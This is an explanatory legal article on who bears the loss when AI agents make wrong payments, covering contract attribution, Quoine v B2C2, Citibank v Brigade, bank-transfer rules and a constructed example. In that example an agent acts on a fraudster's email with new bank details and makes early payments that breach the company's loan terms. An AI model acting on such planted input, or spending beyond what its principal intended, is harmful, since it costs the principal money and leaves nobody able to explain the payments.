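# Who answers when an AI agent makes wrong payments: auditors, boards and counterparties

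## What changes when software decides which payments to make?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose steps towards a goal someone has set, and then carries them out. Companies and consumers now let agents make payments. A company can connect an agent to its invoices and bank account and tell it, in ordinary words, to keep suppliers paid. The person or company the agent acts for is its principal. The mandate is the principal's authorised statement of what the agent may do and should achieve.

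An agent may pay someone the principal never agreed to pay, pay a debt that no longer exists, or spend money in a way that nobody at the company wanted. A series of actions that includes such payments is a bad run. The agent can't explain the payments or bear the loss, so others must. Contract and payment law, financial auditing, and the duties of directors and managers each help determine who those others are, and they require different evidence.

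Letting AI agents pay invoices is a new practice. In October 2026 the card network Visa announced a pilot with BILL and Billtrust, two firms that handle business invoices. Agents in the pilot start and complete invoice payments without human authentication, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). BILL's agent carries a digital stand-in for the customer's payment details, along with instructions on what to pay and how. Many businesses are still wary. In a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size firms, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026), 31% wanted AI from their bank to track bills and expenses, but only 21% wanted it to pay them.

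### How a company normally pays a bill

Most companies of any size pay a bill in five steps. An employee requests a purchase, and the company sends the supplier an order. When the invoice arrives, a manager compares it with the order and the delivery and approves it. Someone in the finance department then releases the money by instructing the bank. A bookkeeper records the payment in the ledger. The last step is reconciliation, often done at the end of the month, when another person compares the ledger with the bank statement and investigates any differences.

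One clerk could do all of this in a morning, but companies split it up because a clerk who could both approve and release payments could invent a supplier and pay himself. If he also kept the books, he could hide the theft. The *Segregation of Duties Handbook*, a guide for local governments, gives an example with four employees. Robert handles cash but cannot change the accounting records or move funds between accounts. Michael, Angela and Beth, who do the other jobs, have no access to customers' payments.

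The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, turns the same idea into a rule. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, binds only federal agencies, but GAO keeps it in line with the main framework that private companies use. It requires managers to separate four responsibilities: authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the money or goods involved. GAO says this separation guards against error as well as fraud and misuse. For example, a second person can catch an accidental double payment as well as a theft. GAO acknowledges that two employees can still collude, and that a small office may have too few people to separate these responsibilities, in which case managers must design some other check.

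The steps also differ in when they catch a problem. Approval is a preventive control because it can stop a bad payment before the money moves. Reconciliation is a detective control because it finds the payment afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, saying they are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud and improper payments. The value of a detective control depends on how quickly someone corrects the problems it finds, which matters a lot when software can send dozens of payments on a Saturday and nobody opens the bank statement until Monday.

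### From fixed rules to instructions

Companies automated bill payment long before AI models existed. An ordinary payment program matches an invoice number to an order number, checks that the amounts agree and schedules the transfer for the due date. Somebody wrote each of those rules, and anybody with access can read them. The same invoice in the same circumstances produces the same result. When the program pays the wrong amount, an investigator can usually trace the error to a bad rule, bad data or a fault in the code.

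An agent starts from a much looser instruction. Visa's *Agentic payments* gives an example: "Fetch and pay all approved invoices for this week." To turn that sentence into fixed rules, a programmer would have to decide in advance what counts as approved, which date puts an invoice in this week, and what should happen when the same invoice arrives twice in different formats. The agent decides these points as they come up, using whatever emails, invoices and records it can reach. Companies want this because real invoices are messy and fixed-rule programs tend to send unusual ones back to a human.

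Payments become harder to predict when software decides which ones to make. In a 2026 draft, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, defined AI as technology that is autonomous. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the term covers an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the output. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, attributes part of this to how developers make the systems. Its *AI and the Law* (2025) points out that a modern AI system learns how to do its tasks from training, rather than only following rules that someone gave it. A manager who knows the exact instruction may therefore still be unable to predict what the agent will do.

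The principal's consent changes too. A person who clicks "confirm" agrees to one payment, with the payee and amount on the screen, while a person who sets up an agent agrees in advance to a category of payments nobody has yet seen. The law firm Ashfords concludes in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) that a clause authorising the technology to act is not enough. It says the principal's wishes have to become limits that the system can apply, such as maximum amounts, approved payees, how often the agent may pay, when it must ask again, and how to stop it. Ashfords treats those limits as the practical meaning of the mandate. That seems right as advice to people building these services, but it works less well as a description of what a principal wants, because people rarely manage to write all of it down as limits.

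Agents also tend to combine steps that companies had kept separate. Grant (2026), in *AI Agent Completes B2B Supplier Payment in Visa and LianLian Trial*, described a live transaction in Greater China in which one agent identified what the buyer needed, suggested and compared suppliers, placed the order and paid, all within set spending and approval limits. A traditional company would divide that work among several people. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that when an agent can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, one identity holds controls that had been separate for decades.

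The oldest reason for splitting payment work among employees is to deter theft, which is less of a concern with an agent because it has no personal need for money. But the split also guards against error and outside fraud. A fraudster who wants to get a false invoice past three employees has to fool all of them, but only has to fool an agent that handles every step once. A second agent could approve the payments, though if it runs on the same model and reads the same emails, it may well make the same mistake. The company can't count on its bank to catch what it missed, either. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

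### Who has to answer

When a clerk sends money to the wrong place, the company can ask the clerk what happened, dismiss them or, in a bad enough case, sue. None of this works on an agent, because an agent has no legal personality. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the firm Gamma Law, explains that under US law an AI system cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability, and a court cannot order software to pay damages. AI systems cannot be liable under English law either. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement on AI harms, published on 7 July 2026, concludes that responsibility therefore has to fall on others, and that existing English law can generally allocate it without a special regime for AI.

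A legislature could change this by making AI systems legal persons, as companies are. The Law Commission has raised the option and called it radical. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Commission sees a risk that such systems would become "liability shields" for their developers, and notes that an AI would need to hold funds and assets to be meaningfully accountable, which would be complex to arrange. An agent may control an account containing millions, but it owns none of the money, so it would have nothing to pay with even if someone could sue it.

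When an AI agent makes a wrong payment, having no one who can explain it may matter as much as having no one to hold liable. *AI and the Law* discusses this problem in decisions by public authorities. An official who refused a visa can say which facts counted and which did not, but an AI system may not be able to. A company faces much the same difficulty over a payment. Its staff can question the agent and get a fluent reply, but that reply may not describe what actually led to the transfer.

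Three groups therefore question the people and firms around the agent. Auditors, the outside accountants who examine a company's accounts, ask whether someone with authority authorised each payment and whether the books record it correctly. The board of directors asks who gave the agent access to the account, who set its limits, and who was supposed to be watching it. Directors may then have to answer those questions themselves. Counterparties, the suppliers, lenders, banks and others that the company pays or contracts with, mostly want to know who pays. A supplier that received money twice wants to know whether it must give some back, which depends on contract and recovery law, while a lender wants to know whether the borrower has broken its promises.

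An answer that satisfies one of these audiences may not help another. For example, a bookkeeper can accurately record a payment to a thief, but the company has still lost the money.

### A constructed example

The following example is constructed. The company does not exist, and the figures are round so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

A company has $3 million in cash and a $5 million loan. The loan agreement requires it to keep at least $2 million in cash at all times, so it can spend only $1 million without breaking the agreement. The company has told its AI agent to pay approved supplier invoices of up to $50,000 each, and to take the discounts suppliers offer to get paid sooner when they save money. Over one weekend, the agent makes 32 payments of three kinds.

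- **Payment A** is $48,000 for an invoice the company has already paid.
- **Payment B** is $45,000 to a fraudster who had emailed new bank details. The staff manual requires an employee to check new details by phone before anyone uses them, but nobody ever gave the agent the manual.
- **Payment C** is a batch of thirty genuine invoices for $40,000 each, which the agent pays 45 days early at a 1% discount. The invoices total $1,200,000, the discount saves $12,000, and $1,188,000 leaves the account.

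| | Money out | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the weekend | | $3,000,000 |
| Payment A (duplicate) | $48,000 | $2,952,000 |
| Payment B (fraudster) | $45,000 | $2,907,000 |
| Payment C (thirty early payments) | $1,188,000 | $1,719,000 |

By the end of the weekend the company is $281,000 below the minimum in its loan agreement.

The duplicate payment is the most ordinary of these failures. Ashfords gives the example of an agent misreading an update and paying a genuine invoice twice. The payment to the fraudster is partly a failure of the company's own arrangements. GAO expects managers to pass written procedures on to the personnel who carry them out, but here the company gave the procedure to its staff and not to the agent. GAO also says, in a footnote on AI, that an organisation relying on AI to execute decisions should have controls over the risks in its data sources, and an unexpected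 email with new bank details is a very risky source.

These two payments don't endanger the loan, since together they cost $93,000 and would have left $2,907,000 in the account. The early payments alone breach the loan term, because they total $1,188,000 and reduce the balance from $3,000,000 to $1,812,000, which is $188,000 below the $2,000,000 minimum. Each invoice costs $39,600 after the discount, so the company would still have had $2,010,000 after paying twenty-five of them. The twenty-sixth reduces the balance to $1,970,400. Like the one before it, that invoice is genuine, approved and under the limit, and it earns the same discount.

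The discount did save money. Giving up $1,188,000 for 45 days to save $12,000 is a return of about 1%, or roughly 8.2% a year, which is more than most companies earn on cash in the bank. The company already owed the suppliers this money, though it was not yet due. But the $12,000 saving came with a breach of a $5 million loan, and loan agreements commonly let a lender demand early repayment after a breach like this one. The payment records alone will not settle whether the instruction to take discounts "where they save money" covered such a trade, because that depends on the instruction's purpose.

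All 32 payments were under the $50,000 limit. That limit caps the damage from any single payment but not the total, and twenty-one payments of $50,000 would have been enough to break the loan agreement. A fixed-rule program told to take every 1% discount could have done the same thing, so the gap in the limits is not peculiar to AI. But somebody would have had to write that rule, and the company could find out who. Here the company gave the agent a one-sentence instruction and left it to work out which invoices to pay early and how many. The approval on an invoice did not help with that, because it showed that the company owed the money but not whether the company had already paid, whose bank account the money was going to, or how much cash the company had to keep.

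## Is the company bound by what its agent did, and can it get the money back from the recipient?

After a weekend like the one in the example, the company would almost certainly fail if it argued to its suppliers that it never agreed to the payments because no employee saw them. Under the rules on attribution, what a company's software does counts as the company's own act. The company has a stronger argument if it accepts that it made the payments and says it made them by mistake. How well that argument works depends on the payment.

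### How the software's act becomes the company's

Most US law on this comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that states can adopt. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. A similar federal law, the E-SIGN Act, covers New York too. UETA's drafters had systems such as automatic reordering in mind, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that the statute also applies to AI agents that buy things for people.

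If a supplier says the company agreed to buy something and the company denies it, a court would first have to decide whether software can form a contract without human review. Under section 14 of UETA, it can. The version Massachusetts enacted, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters explained in their official comments that the intention a contract requires comes from how people program and use the machine.

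The court would then ask whose act it was. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters gave three examples that meet this test: a person types their own name on an emailed purchase order, an employee with authority types it for them, or a computer programmed to reorder goods when stock runs low sends an order with the name on it. A supplier can prove the connection with any evidence, including evidence that a security check worked, which helps if the company blames a hacker. In the payments example, this step is easy because the company's own agent made the payments with access the company gave it.

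The legal effect of the agent's act is a separate question, which depends on the circumstances and on anything the two sides agreed beforehand. A supply contract could provide, for example, that no order above a certain size counts without a manager's signature. UETA covers agreements to buy goods or take a discount, but it excludes bank transfers, which have their own statute.

The closest international equivalent is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an article-by-article guide. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to take it. To identify that person, a court might look at who deployed the system,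 who controlled its settings and who benefited. The action can be attributed to them even if they didn't know about each operation or expect the outcome.

UNCITRAL wrote its older texts on the assumption that companies ran their own software. The new one allows for companies that rent a system and have little control over how it works. Such a company is still the user, and any claim it may have against the software supplier is a separate dispute that doesn't change its position towards the people it paid.

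### Who can undo an error

UETA's right to undo an error protects human beings who make mistakes while dealing with someone else's software. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website can undo the order if the site gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

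The drafters set this limit because two people dealing with each other have a better chance of correcting an error before anyone acts on it, whereas an automated seller may already have shipped the goods. The rule also gives sellers a reason to add a confirmation screen, since doing so removes this risk. Neither reason helps a company whose own software made the error. The drafters called that a system error and mostly left it to the ordinary law of mistake. By the same reasoning, a consumer who uses an AI agent to shop may lose the protection, because the agent made the error.

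Companies have one narrower remedy, which applies when both sides agreed on a procedure for catching errors in their messages and only one side followed it. That side can avoid being bound by an error the procedure would have caught. For example, a company and its supplier could agree that the supplier's system will reject a second order with the same reference number. If the supplier turned that check off, the company could refuse the duplicate.

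Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law would give companies a broader defence. The other party couldn't rely on an automated act if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. UNCITRAL wrote this mainly for AI systems, because their output is hard to predict. But it made the article optional, since some participants thought existing law could already deal with unexpected acts and worried that a special rule would interfere with it. The parties can also agree not to apply the article.

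### Is the software an agent or a tool?

The phrase "AI agent" suggests that the software stands in for someone like a purchasing manager. A purchasing manager can legally bind the company in two main ways. One is through actual authority, which is what the company permitted, judged partly by what the manager could reasonably believe. That test is hard to apply to software. The other is through apparent authority, which a third party can rely on because of how the company behaved, whatever the company privately intended. If a company lets a manager place orders for years and then lowers the manager's limit without telling a supplier, the supplier can still hold the company to an order above the new limit.

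The orthodox view is that software can't be an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of US law carry weight with judges, took that position in 2006. UETA uses the term "electronic agent", but the drafters' comments explain that this means a tool, and that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. UNCITRAL takes the same view, and avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" in its text so that nobody would think the systems had a will of their own.

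Other lawyers doubt that this is enough for modern AI. On a podcast described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman argue that the legal system is unprepared for AI agents that make contracts at machine speed, because contract law developed around human assent and notice. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* lists authority and ratification (a principal's later approval of an act) among the questions lawyers will have to work out. UETA's drafters assumed software that stays within its programming, but they foresaw programs that learn from experience and thought courts might then interpret "electronic agent" differently.

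The choice matters most when the other side has never dealt with the company. Suppose an AI agent with a $50,000 limit orders $60,000 of goods from such a supplier. If the law treats the software as a tool, the order is the company's own act, and the company is bound despite its internal limit unless the law of mistake helps. Under agency law, the supplier would have to prove that the agent had authority. It could lose, because the company never permitted an order of that size and did nothing to make this supplier think otherwise, except perhaps by giving the software its credentials. A supplier that the agent had paid every month for a year would have a stronger case under either approach.

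For payments, the tool approach seems better. The company chose the software and can restrict it, while the supplier usually cannot see the limits. Under agency law, when a human agent exceeds their authority and the principal isn't liable, the supplier can often sue the agent personally. If the company could also avoid liability when its software exceeded its authority, the supplier would have nobody to sue.

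In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy page said it didn't grant the discount after travel. Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded C$650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than a wrong payment. But a court seems unlikely to be more receptive to the argument when the software had access to the company's bank account.

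Businesses that trade with each other regularly can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing their own rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a set of standard terms being drafted for this purpose at the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them.

### Quoine v B2C2: trades at 250 times the market rate

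If the agent's act is attributed to the company, the company is bound by the deal. To get out of it, the company usually has to show that it made a mistake and that the other side knew. This is difficult to show when the other side was also using software. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, meaning that Quoine's program constantly posted offers to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. B2C2 traded on the exchange using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself.

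On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped posting new offers for trades between bitcoin and ether, another cryptocurrency. By 19 April so few offers remained that Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

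That price came from B2C2. Boonen's software normally based its prices on other offers on the exchange, and he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few offers. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the software sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the 12 or so bitcoin it would have received at the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible, and won at trial. Quoine appealed, arguing among other things that its customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake can undo a contract if the mistake concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about it. A court can also set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible part of the law, if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved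 unconscionably.

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the majority, four of the five judges, looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They pointed out that B2C2's software was deterministic, so it would always produce the same output from the same input and could only do what he had programmed. His knowledge mattered from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, so a trader who discovers a mistake can't quietly leave the software running to profit from it. The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that.

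The majority decided that he had not. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had twice reduced the price, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He knew nothing about Quoine's password problem. The judges wrote that he would have had to predict a "perfect storm" of events to foresee this mistake.

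Quoine also lost because of the kind of mistake the customers had made. They had assumed that the exchange would work properly, and it hadn't. The majority considered this a mistake about the circumstances behind the trades, not about a term, because both sides' software had set the prices as its owners intended. The majority dismissed the appeal on the contract claim but overturned a separate finding that Quoine had breached a trust.

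Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He thought it artificial to ask what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, because that leaves out the facts that would normally reveal a mistake, such as the market price on the day of the trades. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would at once have seen a fundamental error. If so, he thought a court could reverse the trades, provided this didn't harm innocent third parties. B2C2 had seen the error immediately, and the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

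The majority's approach gives traders certainty. These traders had chosen a system with no human check before a deal. B2C2's software could have resold the bitcoin within seconds, and it had sold nearly a third of it on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. A trader in that position needs to know whether a sale is final. But Lord Mance's approach gives a more sensible result on these facts, since everyone involved could see that the price was absurd.

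### When nobody programmed the answer

The majority's rule fits Boonen because he typed in the price, but it fits an AI model much less well. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of the supplier or the invoice. The employee who told the agent to pay invoices and take discounts knows the business, but didn't choose the price or the number of payments. A court that insisted on finding a programmer who had foreseen the mistake might never find one.

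Requiring proof that a person knew of the mistake would help whoever benefits from it. Say a supplier's AI agent quotes $4,000 for a part that normally costs $16, and the buyer's agent accepts. The buyer would have to prove that someone at the supplier knew the price was a mistake, but nobody there had looked at it. Two academics, Low and Mik, had warned that automated traders could become immune from the law of mistake if courts only asked what people knew at the moment of the deal. The Singapore Court of Appeal answered that the programmer only needs to have foreseen the type of mistake, not every detail of it. That test works less well when the programmer has not foreseen any particular price.

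The important fact in *Quoine* was that the judges could trace the price back to a decision by Boonen. The majority emphasised that B2C2's software was deterministic, but determinism may be the wrong dividing line. A developer can set up some AI models to give the same output whenever they receive the same input. Such a model would meet the court's definition even though nobody had chosen its answer.

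A later court could rely instead on the judgment's reference to the knowledge of the programmer "or the person running the algorithm". For an AI agent, this could mean the employee who gave it instructions and any staff who saw warning signs while it was operating. The trial judge had also expected the law to develop further when a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". UNCITRAL considered a rule based on how people designed the system and the circumstances in which they put it into operation. It left the rule out, so judges will have to decide which facts matter.

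Lord Mance's test would be easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require a programmer. A judge would only need to ask what a reasonable person would have thought on seeing the transaction. But the test comes from a dissent, so a company planning its payments now shouldn't count on it.

### The basic rule on money paid by mistake

To get its money back in the US or England, the company in the example would usually claim for unjust enrichment, which means that someone has gained at the company's expense without a good legal reason to keep the gain. Judge Park (2022), in *In re Citibank*, called it common sense that anyone who is paid in error normally has to return the money. His examples included an accidental overpayment and a credit to the wrong bank account. Most mistaken payments involve some carelessness by the payer, but that doesn't normally defeat the claim.

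An innocent recipient may have a defence called change of position, which protects someone who honestly altered their affairs because of the payment, so that it would be unfair to make them return all of it. For example, a small supplier might receive an unexpected $48,000, think a customer had settled an old account, and give its staff a bonus it would not otherwise have paid. That might reduce what it has to return. Spending the money on rent it had to pay anyway would not, and neither would spending it after discovering the error.

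Discharge for value protects a creditor who was owed money and received it by mistake. In New York, the creditor must not have caused the mistake by misrepresentation or had notice of it. The rule exists so that creditors can treat a debt as paid without worrying that the payer will later ask for the money back. A 2020 dispute over half a billion dollars raised the question of how far this protection goes.

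### Citibank v Brigade: three approvals and $894 million

Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent about $894 million of its own money, the full outstanding principal. The principal was not due for another three years. The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) traced the transfer to an error in operating a computer program.

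Three people had approved the payment. One entered it, a second checked it and a third gave final approval. To pay the interest, the staff had to enter it in the software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then direct the principal to an internal account. That required changing three settings, and they changed only one. All three people believed that the principal would stay inside the bank, although the software showed a warning that money was about to leave. Human approval, often the first remedy people suggest for AI payments, gives little protection when all the approvers misunderstand the same screen.

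Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others kept more than $500 million, and Citibank sued them.

On 16 February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman ruled for the lenders. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *No $500M Windfall for Lenders in Mistaken Wire Transfer Case* (2022), he did so because they had received exactly what Revlon owed them, had not misled Citibank, and had no notice of the mistake when the money arrived. He thought it would have been close to irrational for them to assume that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank had sent almost a billion dollars by accident.

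The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed the decision on 8 September 2022 on two grounds. The first was that the lenders had seen enough warning signs to be on inquiry notice, which means the law treats them as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have uncovered. SDNY Blog's *Second Circuit*, a post about the ruling, points out that nobody had told the lenders to expect a repayment. Revlon was also in serious financial trouble, and its loan was trading far below face value. A careful lender would have wondered where the money came from and could have found out with one phone call.

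The second ground was that the debt wasn't due. The court held that discharge for value protects only a creditor with a "present entitlement" to the money, and these lenders had no right to the principal until 2023. JD Supra's *What Inquiring Minds Should Have Known* suggests that fairness also influenced the court, since the lenders would have gained a "huge windfall" by keeping the money and would still have the loan they had agreed to if they returned it.

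Either ground would have been enough to defeat the defence. Both also help companies that use AI agents, because the agents are likely to send odd payments and to send them early. But Citibank had three employees who could explain what they had mistakenly believed about that particular payment, and a company that uses an agent may have nobody who can do the same. When an agent makes 32 payments over a weekend, nobody at the company has any belief about them until Monday.

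### Payments A and B

For payment A, the duplicate, this difference probably doesn't matter. The company's staff assumed the agent would pay each invoice once, but it paid this one twice. A court could treat that standing assumption as the mistake. It could also find that the supplier has no reason to keep a second $48,000 for one invoice.

The supplier can't easily rely on discharge for value, because the first payment had already cleared the debt. It might argue that the company owed it another $48,000 on a different invoice, and that argument has some force if the invoice was already due. But the payment presumably carried the number of an invoice that the supplier's books showed as paid, which would have led a careful bookkeeper to ask questions. Change of position is the more realistic defence, so the company should ask for the money on Monday morning, before the supplier can spend it.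 In practice, the two sides may agree to take $48,000 off the next bill.

The claim over Payment B is the easiest to win, because the fraudster obtained $45,000 by deception and has no defence. It is probably also the hardest to collect, because the company has to find the fraudster while there is still money to recover, and thieves tend to move it on quickly. Separate rules determine whether the company's bank has to refund the payment.

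If the fraudster was impersonating a real supplier, the company still owes that supplier $45,000. The fraudster's email can't create apparent authority for the new bank details, because that has to come from the supplier's own conduct. The company has a better case if the supplier's poor security let the fraudster into its email account. Some US courts then ask which side was better placed to prevent the loss. The company's argument would be weak on that point, because it required its staff to phone about new bank details but never told its agent to do the same.

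### Was payment C a mistake at all?

Payment C is the largest by far, and the company has the weakest claim to get it back. All thirty invoices were genuine and approved, the suppliers had offered a discount, and the agent paid the right amounts to the right accounts. The company regrets these payments because of a loan agreement that the suppliers had nothing to do with.

To recover the money, the company would have to identify a mistake and who made it. The manager who wrote the instruction may have known about the $2 million minimum and believed that the agent would keep to it. That belief was a prediction about how software would behave, and courts are generally more willing to return money for a mistake about an existing fact than for a wrong prediction. If the manager never thought about the loan, there was no false belief. Even if someone could show that the agent had misread the company's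 cash position, a court would still have to decide whether an error inside a tool counts as the company's mistake.

*Quoine* makes the claim harder. The customers there had assumed that the exchange would work properly, and the Singapore Court of Appeal treated this as a mistake about the background to the trades. The company's assumption that its agent would keep enough cash in the bank looks very similar. The suppliers also had no reason to suspect a problem, because each saw a customer accept a discount that the supplier itself had offered. For the same reason, the company could not rely on article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, which requires that the other side knew or should have known that something was wrong. If the company argued that the agent had exceeded its authority, the suppliers could answer that the company had let the agent pay their invoices and had never told them about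 any limit on early payments.

The suppliers can keep the money because they agreed to early payment and gave up $400 on each invoice to get it. The Revlon lenders in *Citibank* had no such agreement and relied on discharge for value. The Second Circuit limited that defence to creditors whose debts were already due, and these invoices weren't due for another 45 days. But a recipient needs a defence only once the payer has shown a mistake, so the suppliers' bargain entitles them to the money whether or not discharge for value applies. In *Quoine* too, the valid contracts were a complete answer to the claim for unjust enrichment.

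The company can still ask suppliers to return money as a favour. A supplier that values the company's business might return $39,600 now in exchange for the full $40,000 on the original date. The company needs $281,000 to get back to its minimum, and if it recovers payment A, six such returns would cover the rest.

### What the lender can claim

The lender has a much simpler case than anyone else, because it only needs the bank balance to show that the company's cash fell below the minimum it had promised to keep. It doesn't need to show who made the payments, whether the agent had authority or whether anyone was careless. The company would have broken the same promise if a thief had emptied the account, unless the loan agreement made an exception for theft.

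The lender's options depend on the agreement, but typically it can demand early repayment, stop further lending or charge a higher interest rate. Suing for damages would achieve little, because a weekend below the minimum has probably cost the lender nothing. Early repayment is a far more serious threat, because the company owes $5 million and has only $1,719,000. The choice is the lender's, though many lenders would rather accept a fee and stricter terms than push a functioning business into bankruptcy.

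Getting money back may not repair the breach. If the agreement gives the company a few days to correct a shortfall, the company would need to act quickly, and recovering payments A and B would not be enough, because it would raise the balance to $1,812,000, still $188,000 short. If the agreement has no such period, the breach happened when the twenty-sixth early payment left the account, or slightly sooner if payments A and B had already gone out. Refilling the account on Monday would then only help the company persuade the lender to overlook the breach.

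The lender normally has no claim against the thirty suppliers, who were owed the money and had promised the lender nothing. This could change if the company went bankrupt. Under US law, a bankruptcy trustee can try to recover payments that an insolvent company made to some creditors in the 90 days before it filed, because those creditors did better than the rest. Suppliers can often defend themselves by showing that the payment was made in the ordinary course of business. That would be harder here because the company paid thirty invoices 45 days early in a single weekend. The suppliers might then have to return the money to be shared among all the company's creditors, and claim what they were owed alongside them.

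## When must a bank refund a payment the agent should not have made?

If the suppliers keep their early payments and the fraudster has disappeared, the company may ask its bank for a refund, since the bank is easy to find and can afford to pay. To get a refund, a customer usually has to show that the payment was unauthorised, which is difficult when the payment came from software the customer had deliberately connected to its account.

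### The two-step test for US business payments

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers business payments by bank transfer in the US. All fifty states have adopted it in nearly identical form, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 briefing from the law firm Goodwin. A court would test a disputed payment order, meaning the customer's instruction to its bank, in two steps set out in section 4A-202.

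The first step is to decide whether the customer authorised the order. The Virginia version, the Code of Virginia's *Issue and Acceptance of Payment Order*, treats an order as authorised if the customer authorised it or is "otherwise bound by it under the law of agency". If a court treats the AI agent as a tool, the company authorised all 32 payments. Under agency law, the company could argue that it never allowed the agent to pay an invoice twice, and the bank would reply that the agent had apparent authority.

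Even if nobody authorised the order, the bank may not have to refund the payment. At the second step, the order is still "effective" as the customer's order if the bank and the customer had agreed on a security procedure, such as a password combined with a code from a device. The procedure must be a commercially reasonable way of guarding against unauthorised orders. The bank must also prove that it accepted the order in good faith and followed the procedure.

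The drafters added this step because a bank that receives an electronic message usually can't tell who sent it. Their official comment says that ordinary ideas about an agent's authority are little help when the bank has only a message on a screen. A security procedure gives the bank something it can check, but most procedures only check whether the order came from someone with the right credentials, which the company's AI agent has. At this step, the bank has no duty to ask whether the payment was a good idea or what the company had told its agent.

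New York changed its version on 3 June 2026. New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) prints the old and new wording together. The two steps are the same as before, but the bank now has to prove that it met its own obligations under the security procedure, whereas the old text referred to compliance with the procedure as a whole. The bank must also respect a customer's agreement or instruction restricting which orders it may accept. The new text replaces "written" with "evidenced by a record" here, which makes it clearer that an electronic agreement or instruction counts.

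Such an instruction could have prevented most of the trouble in the example. If the company had told its bank to reject any payment that would take the account below $2 million, and payments A and B had gone out first, the bank would have let through twenty-two of the early payments, leaving $2,035,800, and rejected the other eight. A bank that had time to act on the instruction but ignored it could not rely on the security procedure, and would also struggle to claim apparent authority because it knew about the limit. But a bank doesn't have to follow an instruction that conflicts with its agreement with the customer, so the company would need to check that the bank offers this kind of control.

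### What makes a security procedure reasonable?

A judge decides whether a security procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge looks at what the customer asked for, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, what other security procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.

Two cases about stolen credentials show how courts assess a bank's liability. In *Patco Construction v People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took more than $500,000 from a building company's account over several days. The bank's software had flagged the payments as unusually risky, but nobody acted on the warnings. A federal appeals court held that the bank's procedure was not commercially reasonable. In *Choice Escrow v BancorpSouth* (2014), a company lost $440,000 to a fraudulent transfer after twice turning down the bank's offer to require two people to approve every payment.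 Another federal appeals court ruled for the bank.

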